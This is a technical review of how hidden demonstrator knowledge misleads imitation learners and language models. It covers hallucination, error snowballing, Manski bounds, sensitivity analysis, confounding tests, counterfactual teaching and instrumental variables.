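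They then invented facts about fictional entities, giving some of them names that resembled real ones, such as a city called Bergadena, and others random strings of characters. The name-like entities caused forgetting that grew sharply with their number, but the random strings caused almost none, even with a million new facts. If the model were learning a general habit of answering without knowledge, both kinds should cause similar forgetting. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that the main cause is interference, in which learning about one entity disturbs what the network has stored about similar ones.

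This is strong evidence against cloning as the main cause of the forgetting. It is weaker evidence about whether cloning teaches a model to guess, because both studies counted errors on questions that the model could answer before fine-tuning. A model might also learn to make up answers about random strings without doing the same for real cities. Testing the cloning account directly would require questions that the model could answer neither before nor after fine-tuning.

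### Errors that lead to more errors

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) measured how models respond to their own mistakes. The prompt contained a dictionary that mapped common words to whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn, the user named a word and the model had to add that word's number to a running total. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, so an earlier mistake didn't automatically make later turns count as wrong.

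Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as that share rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect after a history without mistakes, but they also did worse when the history contained errors. The researchers found the same effect in more realistic tests, such as online shopping.

The prompt contained every number, so no private knowledge about the task was missing. But the writer's reliability is also a hidden variable, and past errors are evidence about it. Suppose that 95% of writers make a mistake on 1% of lines and the rest on 30%. The average error rate for a new text is then about 2.5%. After two mistakes in five lines, the writer is probably careless, and the predicted error rate for the next line is 28%. This prediction is sound for a stranger's text, but a model that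 uses it to choose its own next line makes more mistakes because it has already made some. Sinha and colleagues similarly suggest that the model gives the most likely continuation of a text full of errors, and they compare the result to a drift towards an error-prone personality.

The experiment shows that past errors cause new ones, but it can't show that they do so through a belief about the writer, because a model might instead copy a pattern of wrong sums.

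Versions of the Qwen3 models that reason in writing before each answer did not show the effect, even when every past answer was wrong. They had been trained with reinforcement learning to solve tasks, not only to predict text, and their history omitted their earlier reasoning. Either difference could explain the result. Removing the history also helped models that don't reason this way, but telling them to check their answers did not fully solve the problem.

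### Teachers with extra context

A growing share of training text comes from other models. Developers may give a teacher model some extra text, which serves as θ, then record its answers and train a student to produce the same answers without that text.

This is safe when the teacher always receives the same instruction, such as to answer politely, because θ is constant and the student can learn to follow the instruction without seeing it. If the teacher receives a different document each time and the question doesn't determine its contents, the student learns to sound as if it has read a document it never saw. In the earlier error bound, H(θ | C) is zero for the constant instruction, but ln 4, or about 1.39 nats, if the document is a catalogue entry for one of the four shelves.

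A teacher does not need more context than its student. Kaplan and colleagues used a copy of the model from earlier in training as the teacher, and both copies received the same text. Training the model to stay close to this teacher while it learnt new facts reduced the loss of known facts from 15 percentage points to about 2.

The missing part can also be the teacher's reasoning. A poker program that has computed a near-optimal strategy plays well but doesn't explain its moves. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *LeAct*, try to recover an explanation that a language model can learn from. They show the student a situation and the expert's action, and ask it to write several explanations. They then score each explanation z by how much it helps the student predict the expert's action y in situation s:

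Δ = ln P(y | s, z) − ln P(y | s)

The student trains on the two best explanations with a positive score, followed by the expert's action. This process repeats for up to three rounds. The table compares LeAct with direct imitation and with expert iteration. In expert iteration, the student reasons without seeing the expert's action and trains on the attempts that come closest to it. All results are from situations outside the training data.

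| Test | Direct imitation | Expert iteration | LeAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small poker game with unseen cards, distance from the expert | 2.110 | 2.071 | 0.716 |
| Large poker game, distance from the expert | 0.0145 | 0.0053 | 0.0019 |
| Simulated cube stacking, share of cubes placed correctly | 0.398 | 0.436 | 0.578 |

Choosing explanations at random gave worse results in a small poker game, so the scoring contributes to the gain. The first result is about three times better than expert iteration, but Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it is still far from the expert's.

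In the poker games, the expert's strategy is a function of the situation, which the student also sees, so the record lacks only the computation that leads from the situation to the strategy. But a doctor may base a prescription on a blood test that the student never sees. An explanation that mentions a high reading would help the student predict the prescription and earn a good score, so the student could learn to invent blood test results.

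The derivation behind LeAct contains a second factor that could limit this:

P(z | s) / P(z | s, y)

It is small when a student would rarely write the explanation without having seen the action. Yang and colleagues leave it out and score with Δ alone. Their results support that choice for experts that work from a shared context, but provide little evidence about experts with private information.

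### Rare facts and exam rules

Kalai and colleagues explain confident errors without referring to what individual writers knew. Their explanation has two parts, one for pre-training and one for the training that follows.

The first part concerns arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which follow no pattern. Suppose that 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are about people whose birthday appears only once. By an estimate due to Alan Turing, roughly 20% of further statements would then be about people whose birthday doesn't appear at all. The model can only guess those. For N training examples, Kalai and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 99%,

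error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of examples whose question appears only once with an answer, m is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to a question, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. With s = 0.2, m = 364, N = 100 million and δ = 0, the error rate is at least 18%. A model can avoid these errors by always answering "I don't know", but then its output no longer matches the text it learned from.

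In the second part, Kalai and colleagues explain why later training doesn't remove the guesses. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing never lowers a score. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined work this way. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. With t = 0.9, a mistake loses 9 points, so a model that answers correctly with probability p scores p − 9(1 − p) points on average, which is positive only if p is above 0.9.

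The first part resembles the cloning argument. In the proof, the training text contains correct answers from writers who evidently knew them, and a model that answers as often as those writers must sometimes guess. But each question in the proof has one fixed answer, so repeating every birthday in the training text would remove the errors. A book's location changes, so a model could not learn where the book is today from old help-desk chats, however often they were repeated.

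The two accounts lead to more clearly different predictions about later training. One could fine-tune two copies of a model on the same questions, one with answers from writers who look up every fact, and the other with answers from writers who put "I don't know" wherever the model lacks the fact. Both copies then receive the same further training, once with ordinary marking and once with deductions for mistakes. If exam rules are the main cause, how often each copy guesses should depend on the marking, whichever writers it learned from. If cloning is the main cause, the copy that learned from better-informed writers should still guess more under the same marking.

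Fewer errors under the stricter marking would not be enough to show that exam rules caused the guessing, because marking a model's own answers also gives it feedback on which guesses failed. In the padlock experiment, that kind of feedback corrected a delusion that came from copying.

A separate experiment could isolate the effect of generated words by inserting a randomly chosen answer into the conversation as the model's own, then measuring whether the model assigns that answer a higher probability of being true. Self-delusion predicts such a rise, while the rarity of a fact and the way tests are graded give no reason to expect one.

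## Can recorded demonstrations show whether the condition holds?

In general, an engineer can't tell from recorded demonstrations alone whether the target equation holds, however long the record is. Inserting a random answer into a conversation tests for self-delusion because the engineer controls where the answer comes from, and an engineer who has only recordings lacks that control.

### Two games with the same record

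In the original prize-or-frog game, here called the tip-off game, somebody tells the demonstrator where the prize is. Ortega and colleagues reverse the causal arrow in a second version, here called the rigged game, in which the demonstrator opens a box at random and a stagehand slips the prize into it.

| | Tip-off game | Rigged game |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator opens box 1 | 50% of turns | 50% of turns |
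| Demonstrator finds the prize | 100% of turns | 100% of turns |
| Learner that opens a box at random finds the prize | 50% of turns | 100% of turns |

The target equation fails in the tip-off game and holds in the rigged one, but both games produce the same records with the same probabilities. So if a statistical test for hidden influences raises a false alarm on 5% of records from the rigged game, it also raises an alarm on 5% of records from the tip-off game and misses the hidden influence in the other 95%.

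The problem isn't limited to this game. Any record fits a world in which the equation holds. In that world, the demonstrator draws each action from P(X | C) using randomness that affects nothing else, and each outcome is drawn from P(Y | X, C). *Causal Imitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves a counterpart for tasks with many steps. If every combination of state, action and reward has a positive probability in the record, the record also fits a world with hidden influences in which every policy based on the visible state earns less reward than the demonstrator.

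They also point out that such a record can still have the Markov property when θ takes a fresh value at every step. So an engineer who finds that past observations don't improve the predictions hasn't ruled out a hidden intention.

### Actions that vary and actions that don't

Suppose in one context the demonstrator opens box 1 on 60% of turns and box 2 on the rest. Something other than the context must account for the variation. It could be private knowledge of where the prize is, but it could also be a coin toss, or a wish for a mug on some days and a pen on others. If the boxes are labelled, neither the coin toss nor the wish would stop an observer from predicting which object comes out of the opened box.

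Knowledge of the task can narrow down the possible explanations. If the prize is placed in one of two boxes at random before the choice, nobody without information can expect to find it on more than half of the turns, so constant success is strong evidence of private knowledge. This inference depends on the causal assumption that the prize is placed before the choice, which rules out the rigged game.

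Now suppose the demonstrator always opens box 1 and finds the prize on 70% of turns. A constant action can't depend on θ, so a learner that always opens box 1 will also succeed on 70% of turns if nothing else changes. But the constant action is no evidence that the record contains every cause of the outcome. The record omits the prize's location, and if the frequency of each location changes, the success rate will change too. The engineer also has no data on box 2, which might hold a prize on the other 30% of turns or on all of them.

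Even showing that the demonstrator always takes the same action in a given context is hard. After 100 turns without an exception, the true rate of exceptions could still be about 3%. Camera images rarely repeat exactly, so an engineer has to group similar ones to see whether the action varies, and the images in a group may differ in the detail the demonstrator acted on.

### Bounds instead of a single number

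When the record can't determine P(y | do(x), c), it can still limit it. On the turns when the demonstrator chose x, the record contains the outcome of x. On the other turns, x might have led to y every time or never. This gives limits that the economist Charles Manski published in 1990:

P(x | c) × P(y | x, c) ≤ P(y | do(x), c) ≤ P(x | c) × P(y | x, c) + 1 − P(x | c)

The limits differ by 1 − P(x | c), the share of turns in context c on which the demonstrator did something other than x. In the two-box record, the chance of a prize from either box lies between 0.5 and 1. It is 0.5 in the tip-off game and 1 in the rigged game, so no calculation from the record could narrow the range without further assumptions.

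For the unreliable label that is right 90% of the time, the limits are:

| Policy | Lowest possible success | Highest possible success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the labelled box | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Open the other box | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Copy the demonstrator's frequencies | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.82 |

The actual values are at the lower limits because every box this demonstrator left closed held a frog. An engineer who compared only the lower limits would tell the learner to follow the label, which is the better policy, without learning what the demonstrator knew.

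The lower limits also explain the theorem of Ruan and colleagues for a single decision. A policy π can guarantee a success rate of only

Σ_x P(x | c) × P(success | x, c) × π(x | c)

The demonstrator's success rate is the same sum without the last factor. The probabilities π(x | c) add up to 1, so at most one of them can be 1. The guaranteed rate is therefore lower than the demonstrator's whenever at least two of the demonstrator's actions sometimes succeed.

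The remedy also assumes that θ affects either the reward or the next state, but not both, and it adapts the adversarial method GAIL to each case. CAIL-R, the version for hidden influences on the reward, gives more weight to those of the learner's actions that the demonstrator often chose in the same state. These actions have the narrowest limits.

CAIL-T handles hidden influences on the next state. It trains the learner against the worst transitions that are consistent with the recorded demonstrations. Suppose the demonstrator brakes 60% of the time in some state, and half of those occasions lead to a safe state. The chance that braking leads to safety is then at least 0.3 (0.6 × 0.5), so CAIL-T assumes it is exactly 0.3 and that braking leads to the worst state the rest of the time.

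The researchers first sampled 1,000 small random tasks in which θ affected both the reward and the next state, and the learner performed worse than the demonstrator in all of them. In a driving simulation where only the demonstrator knew whether the road was slippery, CAIL-R got a higher reward than behaviour cloning and ordinary GAIL. CAIL-T also performed best in a simulation based on MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records, where the other two methods failed to match the doctors.

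The theory guarantees that the imitator performs at least as well as the demonstrator only if the algorithm's computed worst-case shortfall is zero or less. For CAIL-R, this requires some knowledge of the reward, because if the demonstrator's actions vary and any reward between 0 and 1 is possible, some reward function always makes the computed shortfall positive. The driving result is therefore evidence that cautious weighting helps, but it doesn't show that the weighting fully makes up for what the demonstrator knew and the imitator didn't.

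### How strong would the hidden influence have to be?

Manski's limits allow the demonstrator to know everything. Sensitivity analysis assumes a maximum strength for the hidden influence and then calculates how far the prediction could be wrong. Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, use a common version, the marginal sensitivity model. It compares the odds that the demonstrator takes action x in context c with the odds for somebody who also knows θ:

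1/Γ ≤ odds(x | c) / odds(x | c, θ) ≤ Γ

If Γ (gamma) is 1, θ has no influence on the action. If Γ is 3, knowing θ can multiply or divide its odds by up to 3.

Take a demonstrator who opens each of two closed boxes half the time and finds the prize on eight turns out of ten. How often would a learner find it in box 1? Under the model, no value of θ can be more than Γ times as common on turns when the demonstrator avoided box 1 as on turns when the demonstrator opened it. Box 1 failed on 20% of the turns when the demonstrator opened it, so it would have failed on at most Γ × 20% of the others. For Γ up to 4, the lowest possible success rate is therefore

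0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.2 × Γ) = 0.9 − 0.1 × Γ

A similar calculation gives the highest rate.

| Γ | Lowest success rate | Highest success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| No limit | 0.40 | 0.90 |

Suppose the learner could instead play a game that pays on 60% of turns. Opening box 1 is at least as good unless Γ is above 3, so the engineer has to judge whether the demonstrator could have known enough for Γ to exceed 3. A demonstrator who knows the arrangement and errs on two turns in ten opens the right box with odds of 4 to 1, compared with 1 to 1 overall. Γ is then 4, and the learner's actual success rate is 0.50, the lowest in that row.

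The method is falsely reassuring when the demonstrator is flawless. With no recorded failures, Γ × 0 is 0, so the calculated range is 1.00 to 1.00 for every finite Γ, but the learner in the tip-off game succeeds half the time. The error comes from assuming that Γ is finite. This implies that the demonstrator sometimes opens each box whatever the arrangement, but a flawless demonstrator never opens the wrong box.

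The analyst also has to choose Γ. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) describes setting it from prior beliefs, or calibrating it against limits from a separate method when credible ones exist. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises trusting an estimate if the range is narrow and collecting more data if it is wide. That advice is reliable only if Γ is well chosen, because a small enough value makes any range narrow.

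Even a weak hidden influence can undermine an analysis of a long task, because its effects can multiply across decisions. Ten factors of 1.5, for example, multiply to about 58. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports results from sepsis care and from a trial with autistic children. Comparisons between treatment policies could hold up for influence strengths (Γ) above 5 when the hidden influence affected only one decision, but the analysis stopped being informative at a Γ of about 1.5 when it affected every decision.

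### Comparing several environments

Records from different places can contain evidence that a single record lacks. Suppose many halls run the tip-off game with demonstrators who err on two turns in ten, and some halls put the prize in box 1 more often than others. The table shows three of these halls, but the engineer sees only the last two columns.

| Prize is in box 1 | Demonstrators open box 1 | Success when they open box 1 |
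|---|---|---|
| 20% of turns | 32% of turns | 50% |
| 50% of turns | 50% of turns | 80% |
| 80% of turns | 68% of turns | 94% |

Box 1 succeeds more often in halls where demonstrators choose it more often. We would have no reason to expect this pattern in a rigged game with a stagehand who is sometimes too slow.

*Detecting hidden confounding in observational data using multiple environments* (Karlsson and Krijthe, 2022) turns this idea into a test. Applied here, the test compares two turns from the same hall. If there is no hidden influence, the demonstrator's choice on the second turn should not help predict the first turn's outcome once the contexts and the first choice are known. In this case it does help, because the second choice is evidence about where prizes tend to be in that hall.

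The test assumes that whatever makes the demonstrators' habits differ between halls is unrelated to whatever makes the outcomes differ. Skilled demonstrators may well violate this assumption. If a stagehand is quicker at box 1 in some halls and the regulars there have learned to prefer it, the test raises a false alarm even though nobody knows anything about individual turns. Karlsson and Krijthe show that such related differences can cause false alarms but can't make the test miss a real influence. The test can still miss one if every demonstration succeeds, because there is no variation in outcomes for the choices to predict.

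The test also needs many environments, because the number of environments serves as its sample size. Repeating the test on further turns and combining the results helps. In simulations based on American twin births, with states as environments, the evidence of confounding was stronger when the confounding caused more bias.

A simpler test checks whether the same action in the same context has the same success rate in every environment. It gives false alarms when environments differ for harmless reasons, such as a slow stagehand in one hall. In *Falsification of Unconfoundedness by Testing Independence of Causal Mechanisms*, Karlsson and Krijthe (2025) fit one model of the choices and one of the outcomes in each environment, then test whether the two models' parameters vary together across environments. In another experiment with the twin data, this test detected hidden confounders more often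 than the older methods did. Karlsson and Krijthe call their strategy "not a silver bullet", and its false-alarm rate rose when the models had the wrong form.

### Letting the learner act

The direct test is to let the learner choose, and then compare its results with its predictions. Five turns are usually enough to tell the tip-off game from the rigged one. In the tip-off game, the learner has only a 1/32 chance, or about 3%, of finding the prize five times in a row.

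With the 90% label, a learner that copies P(X | C) predicts a success rate of 1.00 and achieves 0.82. A single frog disproves a prediction of exactly 1.00. The probability that n turns pass without one is 0.82ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 16:

0.82¹⁵ ≈ 0.051 and 0.82¹⁶ ≈ 0.042

A trained model is more likely to predict about 0.99, so one failure could be bad luck. If the engineer runs 25 turns and raises an alarm after two or more failures, there is about a 3% chance of a false alarm when the 0.99 prediction is correct, and about a 95% chance of an alarm when the actual rate is 0.82.

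Smaller gaps take more turns to detect. With a 99% label, the actual rate is 0.98, and the engineer needs 150 turns for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. Gaps are also harder to detect when the predicted rate is not close to 0 or 1. Distinguishing an actual rate of 0.75 from a predicted 0.80 takes about 750 turns if the false-positive and false-negative rates are both held at 5%.

An engineer can save turns by testing the actions that the demonstrator rarely chose, because Manski's limits are widest there. The learner's model predicts a prize with certainty if the learner deliberately opens the unlabelled box, but the actual probability is 0.1, so two such turns produce at least one frog with probability 0.99.

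A prediction can fail without a hidden intention, because the model may have learned the record badly or the contexts may have changed. The engineer should first check the model on demonstrations it did not train on. If it correctly predicts the outcomes of the demonstrator's actions but not of its own actions in the same contexts, the remaining difference is who chose the action. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* similarly relies on the learner's own exploration in practice, although it proves that demonstrations alone can be enough under strong assumptions.

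Detecting the error in the 90% label takes at least one failure. A failure is acceptable if it is a frog, but not if it is a collision or a patient's death. Hess and colleagues note that randomised experiments are often infeasible or unethical. The test also takes longer when failures are rare. If the record implies a failure rate of zero but the learner's true rate is one in 10,000 turns, the engineer needs about 30,000 turns for a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

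Some safer trials don't test the condition. A car company might run the learner in the background while a person drives, then compare its predictions with what happens. But the person still chooses every action, using whatever private knowledge they have, so the trial only adds more demonstrations. A safety driver who takes over at the first sign of danger causes a similar problem if the company leaves those runs out of the results, because the driver's decisions then partly determine which runs remain. A simulator lets the learner choose actions and fail harmlessly, but it can reveal only the hidden influences that its designers thought to include.

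## What can a learner do when the context is not enough?

Sometimes no choice of observed variables satisfies the target equation, and the worst-case bounds are too wide to act on. The learner then needs something the recorded data lack, such as an extra variable, a teacher who watches it practise, or an assumption about how the hidden intention behaves. Recording an extra variable is usually the easiest option if the engineer plans for it before recording starts.

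### Recording the intention

A camera image of a junction doesn't show where the driver wants to go. In *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning*, Codevilla, Müller and colleagues (2017) point out that behaviour cloning assumes the action X is a function of the context C, X = E(C). At a junction, the action also depends on θ, which includes the driver's intentions, goals and prior knowledge, so X = E(C, θ). They therefore add a command, K, to the learner's input. The driver supplies K during recording, and a passenger or a route planner supplies it after training.

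Their training loss penalises the squared difference between the network's steering angle and the driver's, with a similar term for acceleration. Suppose that half the drivers at a junction steer 30° to the left and half steer 30° to the right. A network that outputs the angle a then has an average steering loss of

½ × (a + 30)² + ½ × (a − 30)² = a² + 900

This loss is smallest at a = 0, so the network drives straight on, which no driver did. If K indicates "left" or "right", each case has its own target action and the loss can fall to zero.

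A network that picked one of the recorded directions at random would drive better but would still often fail to take passengers where they want to go. With three equally common directions at each junction, it would follow a passenger's route through four junctions with probability (1/3)⁴, or about 1.2%.

Adding K as one more input is not always enough. According to *Safer End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning and Command Augmentation* (2019), networks trained this way often ignore the command when they drive. Codevilla and colleagues solve this by splitting the end of the network into branches, one for each command. All branches share the layers that process the image, and K selects the branch that produces the action. They report that a vehicle in a simulated town and a one-fifth-scale truck both followed commands while driving from camera images.

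With this method, C and K together have to screen off θ. K doesn't need to reveal all of θ, only the part that links the action to the outcome. But a recorded command can itself depend on private knowledge. Suppose two roads lead to a town, one is closed each day at random, and the driver knows which. In the record, the driver always arrives after the command "left". A passenger who gives the same command without knowing which road is closed arrives only half the time. The process that produces the context has changed, as it did with the inspector's labels.

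Vision-language-action models take written instructions instead of a few fixed commands. Many developers still start from π0.5, a 2025 model of this type, according to *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026). Both top entries in the 2025 BEHAVIOR challenge, a competition on household tasks, were built on π0.5.

An instruction such as "clear the table" adds the person's goal to the context but doesn't specify which object to move first. Some systems therefore add more detailed instructions. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) describes one such system, Hi Robot (2025), in which a language model writes subgoals and a lower-level policy carries them out. If annotators write such subgoals after watching a recording, they should describe what the person was trying to do. For example, if someone knocks over a cup while trying to pick it up, the label should be "pick up the cup", because "knock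 over the cup" would present an accident as the goal.

These larger models may also ignore commands, as earlier ones did. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) describes a "grounding gap" in vision-language robot policies, where information the network has encoded does not control what the robot does.

### Limiting what the demonstrator knows

An engineer can also keep demonstrators from using information the learner lacks. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* gives the example of drivers who slow down because they have heard a forecast of ice. The learner has no forecast, and the ice is invisible. According to the paper, the recording conditions have to match the learner's exactly. The engineer could match them by withholding the forecast from the drivers, or by having them steer using only the images from the car's camera.

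The game with the 90% label shows the trade-off. Copying a demonstrator who always found the prize gave the learner a success rate of 0.82. A demonstrator who sees only the label does best by always opening the labelled box, which succeeds with probability 0.90. A learner who copies this demonstrator also succeeds with probability 0.90, so it does better even though the demonstrations are worse.

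A less informed demonstrator may also show useful behaviour that an informed one never needs, such as testing the brakes to check for ice. However, the method works only for knowledge that an engineer can withhold, which excludes a driver's memory of yesterday's pothole or a demonstrator's desire for a mug. Withholding an ice forecast on a real road could also be dangerous, so some recordings would have to take place in a simulator.

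### Correcting the learner while it acts

Ortega's 2024 note describes a driving instructor who sits next to a student. The student chooses the actions and sees what follows, and the instructor says what the best action would have been. Ortega and colleagues give a training procedure for such a situation, which they call counterfactual teaching:

1. The engineer draws a value of θ, which affects how the world responds. The teacher sees it, but the learner doesn't.
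2. The learner uses the history so far to predict what the teacher would do, and draws its own action from that prediction.
3. The teacher names an action. The learner receives a penalty of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the teacher's action. The teacher's answer stays out of the history.
4. The world responds to the learner's action. The learner has also predicted this response and receives the same kind of penalty.
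5. The learner's action and the response join the history, and the procedure returns to step 2.

The teaching is counterfactual because nobody carries out the action that the teacher names.

A small example shows how this differs from training on recordings. One of two boxes pays on 75% of turns and the other on 25%, and the better box stays the same throughout a run. A demonstrator who knows which box is better opens it on 90% of turns. The example compares 1,600 recorded runs with 1,600 practice runs in which the learner makes the first choice at random. The table covers only the runs in which the first choice was box 1 and it paid nothing.

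| | Demonstrator made the first choice | Learner made the first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Box 1 is the better box | 180 runs | 100 runs |
| Box 2 is the better box | 60 runs | 300 runs |
| Demonstrator or teacher picks box 1 next | 70% | 30% |

In the recorded runs, the demonstrator's choice of box 1 is strong evidence that it is the better box, and one failure does not outweigh it. In the practice runs, a failure is the only evidence. After opening box 1 without success, a learner trained on the recordings opens it again with probability 0.70 and wins the second turn with probability 0.45, which is worse than guessing. A learner trained by counterfactual teaching opens it again with probability 0.30 and wins with probability 0.55.

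The average penalty for a given history is smallest when the learner's probabilities equal the frequencies of the teacher's answers after that history. Because the learner chose its past actions without seeing θ, those frequencies weight each θ by P(θ | do(x), y). The learner therefore acquires the policy that treats its own past actions as interventions.

The two penalties have to train different parts of the learner. According to Ortega's 2024 note, the learner should learn its policy only from the teacher's instructions, and the consequences of an action must not change the policy's parameters. Engineers can ensure this with a stop-gradient, which keeps a training signal from passing back through part of a network. Without it, the network could lower its prediction error by choosing actions with predictable results. If one box always holds a frog and the other holds a prize half the time,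 the frog is easier to predict, whatever the teacher recommends. The learner may still use past outcomes as input when it chooses its next action.

The procedure collects data much as DAgger does, but Ortega and colleagues explain that its purpose is different. DAgger is meant for states missing from the original demonstrations, and its advantage shrinks as the learner gets better at predicting the demonstrator. In the table, a learner trained on the recordings may already predict the demonstrator perfectly, but 70% is still the wrong frequency for its own history. When θ is hidden, the learner still needs the teacher's answers, however much data it has.

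Recordings can't replace the teacher. If the learner opens box 2 where the recorded demonstrator opened box 1, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. The engineer also can't switch to a recording that starts with box 2, because that recording may have a different θ.

A teacher who knows θ also never shows how to discover it. For example, if a player can pay a small fee to look into a box that reveals θ, the teacher has no reason to pay, so the learner never learns to look. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* similarly warns that this policy may not identify θ as quickly as possible.

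### Inferring private knowledge

Without a teacher, the learner has to work out θ for itself. Ortega's 2024 note suggests proposing an explanation ψ (psi) as a substitute for θ. Ideally, ψ predicts both the demonstrator's choices and the world's responses as well as θ does:

P(X | ψ) = P(X | θ) and P(Y | X, ψ) = P(Y | X, θ)

*Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* finds such an explanation by letting the learner practise in the environment. An encoder network reads a run and outputs a belief about ψ, and a second network predicts the next state from the current state, the action and ψ. The two networks train together on runs in which the learner chooses the actions without seeing θ. The actions contain no private information, so the encoder can infer ψ only from how the environment responds.

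The trained encoder then assigns a ψ to each recorded demonstration. Behaviour cloning trains a policy to predict the demonstrator's action from the state and ψ. At deployment, the learner updates its belief about ψ after every step and acts as the demonstrator would if that belief were right.

In one experiment, the learner had to land a simulated spacecraft whose controls for the left and right engines might be swapped. The demonstrator knew whether they were swapped, and the learner could find out by firing an engine and seeing which way the craft turned.

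The method assumes that θ stays constant throughout each run and affects how the world responds. A wish for a mug does not change what is in the boxes, so the encoder could not detect it.

The researchers first tested the method on the five-armed bandit from earlier, where they could calculate the correct policy exactly. A network trained by cloning on histories closely matched the policy that treats its own actions as evidence, so it played much worse than the demonstrator. The new method closely matched the policy that treats past actions as interventions, although it needed practice data and more training.

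They also ran three control tasks: the spacecraft, a two-legged runner with a hidden target speed, and a four-legged robot with a hidden goal. DAgger quickly approached the performance of a learner trained with θ visible. The inference method matched DAgger on the spacecraft and the runner and came close on the four-legged robot, while cloning on histories did much worse. GAIL beat cloning only on the spacecraft.

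In these tasks, the world's responses were partly random. For example, the researchers randomised the runner's too-fast-or-too-slow signal 20% of the time. When the signal was always right, cloning did as well as DAgger. This fits the earlier finding that self-delusion matters when the demonstrator's choices are stronger evidence about θ than the outcomes are.

Swamy and colleagues found a gap between cloning and DAgger on a runner with a reliable signal. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* suggests that this gap may have arisen because the cloned policy had too little data. Its own experiments generated unlimited new demonstrations, so a lack of data can't explain the gaps it found, but the experiments also don't show how many demonstrations the method needs.

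Recordings alone are enough under the much stronger assumption that every run is infinitely long and contains every combination of state and action infinitely often. θ is constant within a run, so it cannot create a misleading association between actions and outcomes there. The learner can therefore estimate from each run how that world responds and how that demonstrator acts. When it later acts, it gives the most weight to the runs whose worlds respond like its own, and copies those demonstrators. A perfect demonstrator in the box game never opens the wrong box, so even an infinite recording would violate the assumption.

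### Inferring private preferences

IDIL, Seo and Unhelkar's method, covers intentions that affect the demonstrator's choices but not how the world responds. The engineer lists the possible intentions in advance, such as which of three landmarks a person is walking towards. The person's intention may change during the run.

IDIL alternates between two steps. It first uses its current model of behaviour to find the most likely sequence of intentions in each demonstration. It then treats these sequences as correct and updates the policy for each intention and the rule for how intentions change. The learner also acts in the environment during training, but it doesn't receive the task's rewards.

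The table compares the total reward of IDIL with that of behaviour cloning and IQ-Learn, neither of which represents intentions. In the last column, IDIL also received the true intentions for 20% of the demonstrations.

| Task | Demonstrator | Cloning | IQ-Learn | IDIL | IDIL with some labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit three landmarks | 22.32 | −7.08 | 6.06 | 20.64 | 22.25 |
| Visit five landmarks | 40.09 | −6.25 | −10.92 | 27.88 | 32.84 |
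| Move boxes alone | −46.8 | −200.0 | −45.7 | −45.5 | −46.0 |
| Move boxes with a partner | −67.6 | −200.0 | −65.6 | −68.3 | −68.2 |

These scores are averages over three training runs, and each is the highest point of a learning curve, so they are somewhat optimistic. People provided the demonstrations for the partner task, and a program provided them for the other tasks.

IDIL had a large advantage in the landmark tasks. But the state in those tasks contains only the walker's position, not which landmarks it has visited, so the inferred intention also serves as a memory. A comparison with a learner that receives the history would show how much of the advantage comes from representing preferences.

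In both box tasks, IQ-Learn matched the demonstrators without representing intentions. IDIL's added benefit in these tasks was recognising intentions. With labels for 20% of the demonstrations, it correctly identified the current intention at 60% of steps in the human demonstrations, compared with about 20% for guessing.

A learner that acts alone can use such a model to choose an intention and keep to it, which would prevent the mixed paths in the earlier corridor example. To serve a particular person, it still has to watch what that person does or ask what they want.

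### Old states as instruments

Demonstrations can also contain disturbances that nobody intended. Suppose a driver corrects every offset from the middle of the lane by steering back by the same amount. The rule is then X = −C, where C is the offset, X is the steering, and positive numbers mean "to the right". A gust of wind pushes the car sideways and, one step later, moves the steering wheel too.

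Let Z be the offset before the gust and U the gust. Each is −1 or +1 with equal probability, and they are independent. The next offset is C = Z + U, and the recorded steering is X = −C + U. The four combinations are equally common:

| Earlier offset Z | Gust U | Offset C | Recorded steering X |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +2 | −1 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | +1 |

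Behaviour cloning with a squared loss learns the average steering for each offset, which is −1 at an offset of +2, 0 in the middle and +1 at −2. The clone therefore follows the rule X = −C/2 and corrects only half of every offset. Here the gust confounds context and action.

The earlier offset Z can separate the driver's rule from the wind. When Z rises from −1 to +1, the average of C rises by 2 and the average of X falls by 2. The wind cannot explain these changes, because its average is the same for both values of Z. The ratio −2/2 = −1 is therefore the driver's own response to C. A variable like Z is called an instrument, and it must influence the context, be independent of the disturbance, and affect the action only through the context.

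Gokul Swamy and colleagues used past states as instruments in *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise* (2022). One of their two algorithms needs a simulator, and the other works from recordings alone. Both compared well with behaviour cloning on simulated control tasks.

The engineer has to know how long disturbances last, because if the gust had already begun when the recorder measured Z, Z would not be independent of it. The method also fails if the driver remembers the earlier offset and reacts to it directly. A single ratio is enough only because the driver's rule is linear. A more complicated rule requires instruments that shift the context in more varied ways.

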